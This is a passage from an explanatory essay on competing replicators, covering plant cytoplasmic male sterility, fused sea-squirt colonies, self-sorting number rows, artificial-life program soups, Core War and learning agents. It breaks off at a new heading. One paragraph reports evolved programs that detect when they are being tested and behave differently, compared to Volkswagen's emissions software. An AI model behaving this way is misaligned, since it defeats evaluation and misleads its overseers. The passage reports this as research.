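Inheritance through mothers creates a new conflict. Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen. Nuclear genes reach the next generation through both, but mitochondrial genes usually do so only through seeds. A mitochondrial gene can therefore spread by stopping pollen production, as long as the plant uses some of the saved energy to make more seeds. This loss of pollen production is called cytoplasmic male sterility, and *Research and Development Strategies for Hybrid japonica Rice* reports that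 biologists have observed it in more than 200 plant species.

Suppose an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. Each seed gets half of its nuclear genes from each parent, so a typical nuclear gene from this plant is in 50 + 50 = 100 seeds. A mitochondrial gene is also in 100 seeds, all of them the plant's own. If a new mitochondrial gene stops the pollen and raises the number of seeds to 110, it is in all 110, but a typical nuclear gene is in only 55.

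Nuclear genes that restore the pollen then have an advantage, which grows as male-sterile plants become common. If half the plants are sterile, the other half father every seed in the population, or 210 seeds each. A nuclear gene in a plant with working pollen reaches 50 of the seeds the plant bears and 105 of those it fathers. The total of 155 is nearly three times as many as in a sterile plant.

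The sterility genes are usually pieces of standard mitochondrial genes fused to unfamiliar sequences, according to *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus*. Their proteins sit in the mitochondrion's inner membrane and probably interfere with the mitochondrion's work, though in most cases nobody knows exactly how this ruins the pollen. Each type of sterility has its own nuclear restorer genes. *Evolution and Molecular Control of Hybrid Incompatibility in Plants* reports that most identified restorers make proteins that can reduce the number of RNA copies of the sterility gene, so the mitochondria produce less of the harmful protein.

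If both the sterility gene and its restorer spread to every plant, the population looks normal. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that the sterility then shows up only in crosses with populations that lack the restorer. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reports a hidden case in thale cress, a small weed whose plants are normally all hermaphrodites. As the title suggests, thale cress populations may once have included both hermaphrodites and females.

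Such a cross is much like switching off one of the opposed thermostats. It removes one side's counter-measure, so the effect of the other side's gene appears. A plant that makes plenty of pollen may therefore contain two sets of genes with opposite effects on pollen production.

Restoring the pollen can also be harmful. In one type of male-sterile maize, many mutations in nuclear genes rescue the pollen but kill any seed that inherits two copies. *Mutations in nuclear genes encoding mitochondrial ribosome proteins restore pollen fertility* traced two of these mutations to genes for parts of the machinery that builds proteins inside mitochondria. Developing pollen with these mutations contained less of the proteins that mitochondria make. The pollen still worked, but in plants with normal mitochondria, pollen with either mutation passed on its genes less often than pollen without it.

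Plant breeders exploit the conflict to produce hybrid seed, which requires one variety to fertilize another. A variety that makes its own pollen may fertilize itself, so breeders use a male-sterile variety to bear the seed instead of removing pollen-producing parts by hand. The other variety supplies a restorer, which makes the hybrid crop fertile (*A New and Unified Nomenclature for Male Fertility Restorer (RF) Proteins*).

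### Sea squirts that fuse

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* lives in colonies of small, genetically identical bodies connected by blood vessels. Every week, the colony grows a complete new set of bodies from buds. When two colonies touch, their blood vessels either fuse or set off an inflammatory reaction that keeps them apart.

One gene region determines which happens. Each colony has two versions of it, and two colonies fuse if they share at least one. Most populations have more than 300 versions, according to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*. If 300 versions were equally common, two unrelated colonies would have about a 1.3% chance of being compatible. Two full siblings whose parents had four different versions between them would have a 75% chance. Most colonies that fuse are therefore relatives, although the rule doesn't measure kinship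 directly.

After fusion, stem cells move through the shared blood, including the germline stem cells that produce eggs and sperm. Germline stem cells travel to the new buds during a 48-hour period each week, so cells from both colonies can arrive in the same bud and compete to form its reproductive organs. Sometimes one colony's cells produce all the eggs and sperm in both colonies, and this can continue for years after the two are cut apart; in other pairs, both colonies' cells contribute (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023, *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*).

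Fentress and De Tomaso found that in 15% of the pairs that could fuse, the same colony won completely in repeated trials. The advantage is heritable and belongs to the stem cells themselves. Cells transplanted from a winning colony into a losing one make eggs and sperm there, but cells transplanted the other way don't.

To find out what winning cells do differently, researchers placed cells on a filter with tiny pores and counted how many crossed it in four hours. More of the winners' cells crossed, and they moved in larger clusters. In living colonies, the winners' cells were slightly better at occupying the places where eggs and sperm develop. Treating losers' cells with a growth factor made their clusters larger. It is less certain that larger clusters make a colony win, because the evidence for that link is a correlation.

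It is hard to say whether fusion is a merger or domination. The two colonies share blood vessels and act as one animal, but all the sperm may come from only one of them. Apart from blood, their body tissues stay separate, so a body built by one colony may spend its life feeding the other's eggs. If the partners are full siblings, the colony that loses out still passes on some of its genes, because each of its sibling's eggs carries, on average, half as many of them as one of its own would.

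Different colonies can win the body and the germline. In some fused pairs, one colony's immune cells digest the other colony's bodies. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that the digested colony's germ cells often survive and take over some or all of the surviving colony's reproductive organs, so the digested colony can be the only parent of the next generation.

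Separating the colonies doesn't undo this. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes an experiment in which researchers let colonies with different inherited colours fuse for a few days, separated them, and bred each with a third type of colony. Some of the offspring had the former partner's colour genes, and in a few cases all of them did. The effect persisted after 15 rounds of budding. This version of the switch-off test is therefore incomplete, because cutting the blood vessels removes the rival's body but leaves its stem cells behind.

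*High fusibility and chimera prevalence in an invasive colonial ascidian* notes that the suggested benefits of fusing into a chimera include faster growth, better survival and greater tolerance of harsh conditions, but that researchers have rarely tested them.

### Bodies built from two species

A chimera is an animal with cells from two genetically different sources. If the sources are different species, their cells may build different anatomies. Biologists have made chimeras from pairs of newt and salamander species, and some lived for years. Cells from different species can therefore maintain a working body together, but it is harder to predict which body they will build.

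Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, ask what would happen if someone mixed stem cells from two flatworm species in one worm. A flatworm's stem cells can rebuild a missing head, and they stop when the head has the right shape for the species. The mixed worm might grow one species' head shape (domination), grow something in between (compromise), or remodel itself forever because neither set of cells ever reached its stopping point (mutual disruption). Zhang and colleagues considered the outcome entirely unclear.

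Grafted tissue sometimes takes a form that suits its new location. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1956 experiment in which a tail grafted onto an animal's flank changed into a limb, the structure that normally grows nearer that spot. One animal can also change another's development with a chemical signal, which is more like changing a thermostat's setting than overpowering its heater. Axolotls are salamanders that normally keep their larval form for life, but when one is surgically joined to a newt, thyroid hormone from the newt can turn it into a land-dwelling adult.

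Frog–axolotl chimeras are a more direct test. Vasilios Nanos, a doctoral student in Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, made them by grafting the developing tail of an axolotl onto a frog tadpole. According to preliminary results that Newswise described ahead of a conference talk in January 2024, nerves, blood vessels and immune cells from the two animals had grown into each other, and the two species' systems were working together.

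This shows that the parts can connect, but the announcement doesn't describe the tail's final shape or what happened to it when the tadpole became a frog. Thyroid hormone makes a tadpole's own tail dissolve at that stage, while an axolotl keeps its tail for life. If the grafted tail dissolved, the frog's signals would have overridden the axolotl's usual development. If it survived, the result could be a frog with a tail, which neither species normally produces.

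### Sorting arrays with mixed rules

With living cells, it is difficult to rule out a hidden mechanism. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a much simpler model, a row of 100 numbers that sorts itself. Normally one program moves all the numbers in a list. Here, each number is a "cell" that runs its own copy of a sorting rule, and all the cells act in parallel. To sort from smallest to largest, they use these rules:

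- Bubble: compare yourself with your neighbours. Swap with the left neighbour if it is larger, or with the right neighbour if it is smaller.
- Insertion: if everything to your left is in order and your left neighbour is larger than you, swap with it.
- Selection: start with the leftmost place as your target. If the cell there is larger than you, swap with it. If it is smaller, make the next place to the right your target.

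Each rule sorts the row when every cell uses it. Selection does this in about 1,096 swaps on average, compared with 2,449 for Bubble and 2,483 for Insertion. Zhang and colleagues then gave each cell one of two rules at random and ran 100 trials for each pair. The mixed rows always ended up fully sorted:

| Rules in the row | Average swaps | Peak clustering | Peak in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 1,741 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
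| Bubble and Insertion | 2,476 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and Insertion | 1,535 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Each mixture's swap count fell between the counts for its two rules alone. Bubble and Insertion only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair from the row. A random row of 100 different numbers has 100 × 99/4 = 2,475 wrongly ordered pairs on average, so any mixture of these two rules needs about 2,475 swaps. Selection needs fewer because it can swap cells that are far apart.

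The clustering columns show that cells with the same rule gathered together during sorting, although no rule includes an instruction to do so. Clustering is the share of cells whose neighbour runs the same rule. It starts at about 0.5, because the rules are assigned at random, and returns to about 0.5, because a cell's final place depends only on its number. For Bubble and Selection, clustering peaked 42% of the way through the process. The other pairs peaked about a fifth of the way through, as did a mixture of all three rules, which reached 0.62.

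In the controls, the cells had two different labels but followed identical rules. Clustering still peaked at 0.57 to 0.65, probably because a peak is the highest of many fluctuating values. The mix of Bubble and Selection had the highest peak, but the mix of Selection and Insertion exceeded its control by more (0.12 compared with 0.07).

Zhang and colleagues suggested that clusters form because cells with the faster rule reach their places first and so end up together, and that the slower cells then catch up and split the groups. To test this, they used rows with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. Equal numbers can stand in any order, so the final sorting no longer has to break up the clusters. In the two pairs that included Selection, clustering rose and stayed high, finishing at 0.65 with Bubble and 0.70 with Insertion. For Bubble and Insertion, which need almost the same number of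 swaps, it peaked early at 0.63. This supports the explanation but doesn't account for the slight clustering of Bubble and Insertion when all the numbers were different. That may come from where cells move rather than how fast, since Insertion cells, unlike Bubble cells, have to wait for everything to their left to be in order.

### Opposite directions

In another experiment, one rule sorted the row in ascending order and the other in descending order. Sortedness is the percentage of cells larger than their left neighbour, so an ascending row scores 100 and a descending row scores close to 0. All the rows started near 50.

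| Sorted upwards | Sorted downwards | Final sortedness | Nearer to the direction of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5 | Bubble |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73 | Bubble |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31 | Selection |

The row ended closer to Bubble's direction in both pairings that included Bubble, even though Selection needs less than half as many swaps when it sorts alone. How fast an algorithm sorts alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it does against another, just as growth in isolation was a poor guide for some of the competing species.

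The cells' rules may explain this, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. An Insertion cell acts only when everything to its left is in order, and a rival sorting the other way keeps spoiling that order. A Selection cell gives up a place whenever a cell that should come before it is already there, and it doesn't go back to try again. A Bubble cell has no such conditions. It can move in either direction and reacts whenever a neighbour is on the wrong side.

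Sortedness rose steadily with Bubble and Insertion, and fell almost steadily with Selection and Insertion. With Bubble and Selection, it dropped sharply, recovered to about 48, and dropped again before levelling off.

Zhang and colleagues describe the end state as a dynamic equilibrium, in which the overall pattern stays the same but individual cells can still move. Suppose the two leftmost cells are a 3 that runs Bubble in increasing order and a 5 that runs Insertion in decreasing order. If the 3 is on the left, the 5 swaps with it, and the 3 then swaps back. Without interference from other cells, they would repeat this forever. The final sortedness could be called a compromise, but the outcome also has features of mutual disruption, because neither rule completes its task and some cells may never stop moving.

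### Minimal agency or different speeds?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the rows as a very simple form of agency. By a "goal" they mean much the same as Flint's target set. As evidence, they cite what they call delayed gratification, in which a row sometimes becomes less sorted for a while and then more sorted than before. They tested whether this changed when some cells were damaged and couldn't move as their rule requires. Their measure of it rose from 0.24 with no damaged cells to 0.37 with three when the cells ran Bubble, and from 1.10 to 1.19 when they ran Insertion. Selection showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues argue that the increase shows a response to obstacles and not just random backtracking.

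They see clustering as a further, unprogrammed tendency, in which cells behave "as though they have a strong affinity for each other". They also suggest that the row may be aiming for a particular amount of clustering.

Clustering can also be read as only a side effect of rules that move cells at different speeds or in different places. The authors' explanation supports much of this reading, and they accept that everything in the row follows from the rules. But they think that understanding each rule is a poor way to predict what a mixture will do, and the clusters were a surprise even though the system has no hidden parts.

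Flint's definition can separate these readings, because it treats a target as something a system returns to after a disturbance. Sorting is a target in this sense, because if someone swaps two different numbers in a sorted row of Bubble cells, the cells put them back. But if someone broke up a cluster in a sorted row with repeated numbers by exchanging a Bubble 5 with a Selection 5, no cell would respond, because the rules only act on differences between numbers. Clustering therefore happens during sorting without being a target.

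Clustering could still help to predict what happens in real chimeras. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a worm with stem cells from two species would become a patchwork of tissue islands, each following one species' anatomy. Islands alone would be weak evidence for this, because they also form when the cells have no conflict over anatomy. *Three Dimensional Visualization and Fractal Analysis of Mosaic Patches in Rat Chimeras* found them in the livers of rats made from two groups of cells of the same strain, one of which carried a gene for a green fluorescent protein. A better test would be whether each island in a mixed worm builds its own species' structures, and whether the islands are larger or more distinct than those in a worm made from two sources of the same species.

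## Artificial-life experiments: takeover, parasites and symbiosis

Artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software, has worked since the 1950s with systems as transparent as the self-sorting rows. Its organisms are programs, lists of numbers or small neural networks, so an experimenter can read every rule that governs them. The experimenter can also save the state just before two of them collide, change one thing and rerun the collision. Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* describes a browser-based tool that lets users save the state of a world of competing neural networks, adjust its settings and compare the results.

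Knowing all the rules doesn't make the outcome of a collision easy to forecast. In Ge and Cheng (2026), *Neuroevolution Arena*, cells with their own neural networks compete on a grid of 10,000 places. Ge and Cheng trained six kinds of controller three times each, froze the networks and made them compete. Controllers that learned during their lifetimes had scored higher in training than those that only evolved, but the winner of a contest between two kinds depended on the network's design and on which of the three trained versions took part. When all six kinds met at once, the winner also changed with the match conditions. Three training runs per kind is a small sample, but it's enough to show that training scores can be a poor predictor of which controller wins.

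### Barricelli's numbers

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran some of the earliest artificial-life experiments in 1953, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. At every step, a number n moved n cells, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If it landed on a cell that had already held another number, m, it also placed a copy of itself m cells from where it had started. A number could therefore multiply only among other numbers. Barricelli thought that genes had started out as independent organisms and had joined because they helped each other reproduce.

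Two numbers collide when both would enter the same cell. For example, a 3 in cell 10 and a 1 in cell 12 would both enter cell 13. Barricelli tried several rules, which he called norms, for handling these collisions. One norm leaves the cell empty. Others write a new number there, which acts as a mutation.

Barricelli started from random numbers and saw groups form that copied themselves as a unit. He reported that some could repair damage, and that others were parasites, which could reproduce only beside a host. But when he used one norm throughout the row, a single simple organism took over and the world began repeating itself. He reported that he could delay this by using different norms in different parts of the row, or by running several worlds and exchanging pieces between them.

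Barricelli lacked the computing power to test these claims rigorously. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt his worlds and added a two-dimensional version that he had only speculated about. Under the norm that empties contested cells, crowded rows collapsed and then regrew, while sparse rows filled gradually. In two dimensions, sparse starting numbers also formed dense, repeating patterns.

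These results are mostly about how patterns form. Ashford and colleagues propose testing what happens when an established organism is hit, by sending a single number into it and recording how often the organism survives for different numbers and starting distances. That would directly test whether the organism is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, since it would measure which disturbances the organism recovers from.

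### Core War and Tierra

In Core War, a game that became known through a 1984 *Scientific American* column by A. K. Dewdney, people write programs called warriors that try to crash each other, and the last one running wins. The warriors start at random places in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction. Code and data are stored in the same cells, so a warrior can overwrite its rival's instructions. If it puts an instruction called DAT where a rival is about to run, that part of the rival stops for good. Some warriors scatter DATs throughout the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

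Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs evolved without an organised contest. He wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions and put it in a shared memory, where its descendants competed for space and processor time. Copying errors produced new kinds of program. Some had only 45 instructions and no copying code of their own, so they reproduced by running a neighbour's.

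These parasites had less to copy, so they could reproduce faster than their hosts. But they couldn't replace the hosts completely, because a memory full of parasites would contain no copying code for them to use. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Nobody designed the parasites, but someone who looked closely at the rules might have predicted them, because Ray let programs run each other's code.

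### A soup of random programs

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether such programs would arise if nobody wrote one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and only ten of them are instructions in the language they used. Those ten move two pointers along the program, raise or lower a byte by 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or make a loop. The simulation then repeats four steps:

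1. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, making a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the left. The instructions can overwrite any byte in the string, including each other.
3. It stops when the program ends, or after reading 8,192 characters.
4. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup, however much they have changed.

The programs have no score or task, and the simulation never copies them. At first they only scramble each other. But in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs (rounds of pairing). When a self-copying program is on the left of a pair, its loop copies it over the program on the right. Both copies then go back into the soup, where each can do the same to its next partner.

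A replicator that can take over a soup of programs often fails to do so. When researchers put one hand-written replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. In half of its first encounters, the replicator is on the right, and the program on the left may destroy it before it can run.

A soup with a well-established replicator is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, and its target is a soup full of copies. The random programs that the replicator overwrites, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call food, have no comparable target. So the takeover shows how one target spreads, which isn't quite a collision between two.

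Replicators sometimes compete with each other after they emerge. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, but it could not tolerate bytes with the value zero. Zeros then spread through the soup, and another family of replicators took over. In a different programming language, Forth, one replicator filled a two-dimensional grid, and its descendants then split into several competing versions. Even after a long time, no version had displaced all the others.

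### Finding a replicator and spreading it

The 2024 study concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Two of its authors have since helped to revise that. The original experiments could detect a replicator only once it had taken over the soup, so they measured its appearance and its spread together. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, separate the two with a test that runs a program through five generations with random partners and checks how many of its bytes persist. They then counted how many programs they had to test before finding a replicator:

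| Source of programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Pairs modifying each other in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Completely random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the pointers exactly one program apart, so that a simple loop copies each byte to the matching place in the partner. Choosing random bytes with a little thought can therefore produce replicators much faster than the soup does. Replacing every byte at once may be a bigger change than any that happens in the soup, but Knierim and colleagues needed just 1.9 million tests even when they changed only one byte in 200 at a time, using the best mix of bytes.

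A takeover still requires interaction, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite. In another experiment, the researchers cancelled any interaction that joined pieces of copied code into combinations above a set complexity. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. Anyone forecasting what will happen in the soup therefore has to predict separately whether a replicator will appear and whether it will survive long enough to spread, because the same rule can affect the two differently.

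### When stealing stays rare

In *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), programs also compete for energy. The soup contains 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes, which run as machine code for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. Each epoch, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets a partner. Both run at once in the same memory, and each instruction uses one unit. The program with more energy runs faster. If one has 60 units and the other has 20, the first has a three in four chance of running the next instruction. As before, a program reproduces by overwriting its partner.

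One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of it is lost on the way. Suppose that copying takes 11 instructions, the length of an efficient hand-written replicator, and that one theft takes 16 units. The change in a program's energy is then:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Stealing stayed rare, even though the programs have no memory of earlier meetings and, in the main experiment, meet at random. Under those conditions, standard replicator dynamics would predict that every program ends up stealing.

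Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and copying. A pair of thieves wastes energy and slows down, so it is less likely to finish a copy. Programs that don't steal save energy from one epoch to the next, and may then be fast enough to overwrite a thief before it finishes copying. In one test without mutations, stealing programs that started as 1% of the soup never reached 20%.

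The loss of stolen energy can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers varied the share that a thief keeps from 25% to 95%, the average share of stealing programs stayed between 17% and 21%. They therefore built a simpler model in which players always steal or never do, and changed only the order of events:

| How the model decides who gets copied | Who takes over |
|---|---|
| By energy after the players interact | Players that steal |
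| By energy before they interact, with copying afterwards | Players that don't steal |
| By energy before they interact, with copying before they interact | Players that don't steal |

The payoffs are the same in all three versions. In the first, a thief can use the energy it steals to win the right to reproduce. In the second, the energy arrives too late to affect which player reproduces. In the third, one player replaces the other before they interact, so thieves only meet thieves, much as *homo moralis* does best when everyone meets their own kind. When the order of events could also evolve, players that didn't steal took over as long as mutual stealing did not increase the total energy. When mutual stealing did increase it, non-stealers still kept a substantial share of the population.

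Although these programs rarely steal, they still reproduce by erasing their partners, so "cooperation" here means only that they leave the partner's energy alone. Cooperation can also depend on the surroundings. When some places received much more energy than others, randomly paired populations collapsed into simple programs with little energy, while populations in which programs met only their neighbours kept more energy and evolved more complex code.

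### Copying while solving problems

A program in a soup can also carry code that does something other than copy. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random Z80 programs among 32 niches, each with a different mathematical formula to calculate. A program that gets three test inputs right is more likely to meet a partner than one that fails, which still has a 30% chance. Solving the task gives a program more opportunities to reproduce, but its own code must still do the copying, and it has only 32 bytes for both jobs.

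The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a more compact replicator took over. It copied itself with a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for code that calculates the formula, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Anyone who had stopped the experiment before then would have concluded that copying drives out problem-solving.

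The evidence that the combined programs came from a merger between a replicator and a problem-solver is weak, although they look as if they did. Cicala and colleagues didn't systematically study whether code from two parents was combined, and most of the dominant replicators they inspected simply copied themselves. The useful code may have evolved within a single lineage.

Mixing between niches helped with harder tasks. In most runs, programs chose 5% of their partners from the whole population and the rest from neighbours in their own niche. With no outside partners, no niche solved anything harder than a straight-line formula. When programs chose half their partners from the whole population, they also solved fewer tasks than at 5%. Some contact allowed programs that had solved easy tasks to seed the niches that had harder tasks.

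The researchers also made programs less likely to meet a partner if they took many steps to solve their task. In a minority of runs, programs evolved a way to tell a test from a real encounter. The test places its input in a part of the processor that always contains zero during reproduction, so these programs stopped early whenever that value was not zero. This is a small example of the problem Hendrycks illustrated with Volkswagen's emissions software.

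### Digital Red Queen

The programs in these soups are at most 64 bytes long. Core War warriors can use more elaborate tactics, and people have been writing them for four decades. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors, and used simulated battles to choose which ones to keep. A warrior scores higher the longer it survives and the fewer others survive alongside it. The search keeps the best warrior of each of many types, defined by how many processes it starts and how much memory it uses. Without this sorting by type, the search produced worse warriors.

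They first evolved a separate opponent for each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved program won or tied, and for 89.1% at least one won outright. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% on average. But a single evolved program beat or tied just 27.9% of the human-written warriors. Most had learned to beat one opponent and learned little that worked against others.

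The main experiment starts with one human-written warrior and adds an opponent each round. The first round evolves a warrior to beat the original, the next evolves another to beat both, and so on. The name Red Queen comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Kumar's team ran this from 96 starting warriors. They also tried versions in which each new warrior faced only the latest winner or the last three.

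They then tested the winners from each round against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied more of these warriors. The best example in the paper beat or tied about 85%.

Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all 317 opponents. Over the rounds, these scores became more alike, even between runs that had started with different warriors. They also had another model turn each program's source code into a list of numbers, but the variation in these numbers between runs stayed about the same. They liken this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects, and suggest that the behaviours may be approaching a universal attractor.

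That idea is promising for forecasting, because it would let an observer predict how a warrior fights without knowing where it started. The evidence is still modest. The convergence is visible only in averages over many runs, and at the measured rate, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All 96 runs also used the same language model, scoring rule and search method, which could have pushed them in similar directions. Part of the slowdown within each run comes from the experiment's design, since each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing list of opponents.

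Training warriors against up to ten earlier winners, rather than only the latest one, also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among them by 77%. Training against only the latest winner does not penalize a warrior for losing the ability to beat earlier ones.

### What the code can predict

Kumar's team also tried to predict a warrior's overall record without running any battles. They fitted a simple linear model to numbers representing the warrior's source code, to predict what share of the 317 human-written warriors it would beat or tie. The model accounted for a little under half of the variation between warriors (R² = 0.46). That is better than one might expect, because each record summarizes 317 simulations of 80,000 steps, and a small change to a warrior's code can reverse the result of a battle.

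You can't tell from overall records who will win a particular battle, though. If warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all three could have the same record. The prediction also concerns warriors that were all produced by the same method and fought a fixed set of opponents, and it might be much less accurate for other kinds of programs.

A program's code gives a rough idea of its general strength. Its training history helps too, because a program that has faced many opponents is more likely to do well against a new one. The best way to find out which program wins a specific collision is still to run it. That takes little computing time in Core War, but it isn't always possible with systems outside a simulator.

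### Petri dishes with learning networks

In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, the competitors are neural networks that keep learning while they compete for space on a grid, unlike Core War warriors, which do not learn during a battle. Each network takes only a cell and its immediate neighbours as input, and proposes a change to that cell. If several networks propose changes to the same cell, the proposals compete.

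Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, set out the rule. Each network's proposal includes one list of numbers for attack and another for defence. For networks A and B,

strength of A against B = similarity(A's attack, B's defence) − similarity(A's defence, B's attack)

The similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A network adds up its strengths against all its rivals, and against random noise that stands for a harsh environment. Its weight in the cell is then

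weight of A = e^(A's total strength) / (sum of e^(total strength) over all competitors)

The cell changes by the weighted average of all the proposals. A network with a weight of 0.4 or less dies out in that cell.

Suppose only A and B compete for a cell, with no noise. If their similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, their strengths are 0.5 and −0.5 and their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so B dies out in that cell. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and both survive. Three networks can never share a cell, because each needs a weight above 0.4 to survive and the weights add up to 1.

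Every network has the same goal, to hold as much of the grid as possible. It repeatedly adjusts itself in whatever direction would have increased its total weight across all the cells. Two networks can't both hold the whole grid, so a network with a successful rival can reach its goal only in part. Sakana AI reports cycles, defence of territory and spontaneous cooperation.

Berdica and colleagues found that without careful tuning, these worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or end with one network holding every cell. In their comparison, worlds with the original settings turned to noise, while settings chosen at random produced some regular cycles.

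To keep the worlds active, they added selection from outside. They ran 30 worlds at once and scored each on how much its behaviour differed from that of worlds they had already seen and how different it looked from the others. Every five rounds, they replaced roughly the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds. Over 500 rounds with seven networks in each world, several networks coexisted in nearly every frame. Selection favoured settings that make learning faster and noisier, which stops the networks from settling.

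The coexistence is real, but it isn't evidence that competing networks tend to coexist, because a world that froze or fell to one network would usually score badly and be more likely to disappear. The untuned worlds, which usually end in much duller ways, are a better starting point for forecasting an ordinary collision between two such networks.

### How much the rules decide in advance

In all these worlds, a designer decided what happens when two systems try to control the same place. The soups overwrite one program with another, the Petri dishes blend the networks' proposals, and Core War lets one program kill another's processes. These rules can make some outcomes impossible. If the threshold for survival in a Petri dish were 0.5 instead of 0.4, no two networks could share a cell. Overwriting makes domination likely, since the losing code is usually gone and can't recover if someone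 removes its rival. The test of switching one system off therefore reveals little about the loser in a soup.

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) construct a one-dimensional world in which moving "heads" read and write symbols. A head can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, but it halts if it comes close to another head or enters a cell that another has marked. They prove that no pattern in this world can both make unlimited copies of itself and do more than sit still. The collision rule therefore prevents takeover by a replicator, whatever programs the heads run.

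Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. When they added a hand-written replicator to the soup, its copies often took over quickly, so takeover is an attractor in this soup. But no replicator appeared when they started from random programs, even after billions of program executions. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, so chance was very unlikely to produce one.

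Even the rule for which program supplies the energy to run instructions can change the result. In a variant of the energy experiment, Jha and colleagues let neighbouring programs share energy as well as steal it, and always ran the one with more energy first. When each program used its own energy to run instructions, and each transfer was fixed at 16 units, stealing became common. When the energy came instead from the program whose memory was being used, sharing became common. Either result alone could mislead a reader about whether competition leads to stealing.

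The rules don't fully determine the outcome. A takeover occurred in 40% of runs of the same soup. Ray's rules allowed parasites without requiring them, and 96 Core War runs arrived at similar behaviour through different code. Researchers can test whether a result depends on a particular rule by changing that rule. Cicala's team removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives, which their compact replicators had relied on. Another compact kind evolved, which copied one byte at a time in a loop. It took over more slowly, and did so consistently only when programs had tasks to solve. Without tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

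## Learning agents trained against each other

The networks in Sakana AI's Petri dishes learn while they compete, so each has to adapt to rivals that are also adapting. Most research on this situation uses reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to favor actions that have led to reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to experiment.

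Q-learning is a simple version. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that each action will lead to in each state. After every action, it updates the estimate for that action and state:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If the surroundings follow fixed rules, the estimates become accurate as long as the agent keeps trying every action.

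A second learner breaks that guarantee, because the rules no longer stay fixed. Suppose tenant A in the heating game learns this way, with α = 0.1 and no concern for the future. While tenant B chooses mild, A correctly learns that the extreme setting is worth 4. If B then switches to extreme, the same choice is worth only 2, but A's estimate is still 2.7 after ten more rounds. When A eventually reacts, B's estimates become outdated too.

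### What training changes

Training changes an agent's policy but not its reward function, which the designers write in advance. The policy may come to include intermediate aims, such as blocking a door, that bring in reward only because a rival is there. The two agents may also settle into a joint pattern, such as a shared price, that is not part of either agent's reward function.

People use "emergent goal" for both an intermediate aim, which belongs to one agent, and a joint pattern, which belongs to the pair. Only the joint pattern can be an emergent target, and only if the pair returns to it after a disturbance.

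An agent may keep its intermediate aims after its rival is gone, but if training continues, those aims may fade because they no longer increase its reward.

### Apple gatherers and wolves

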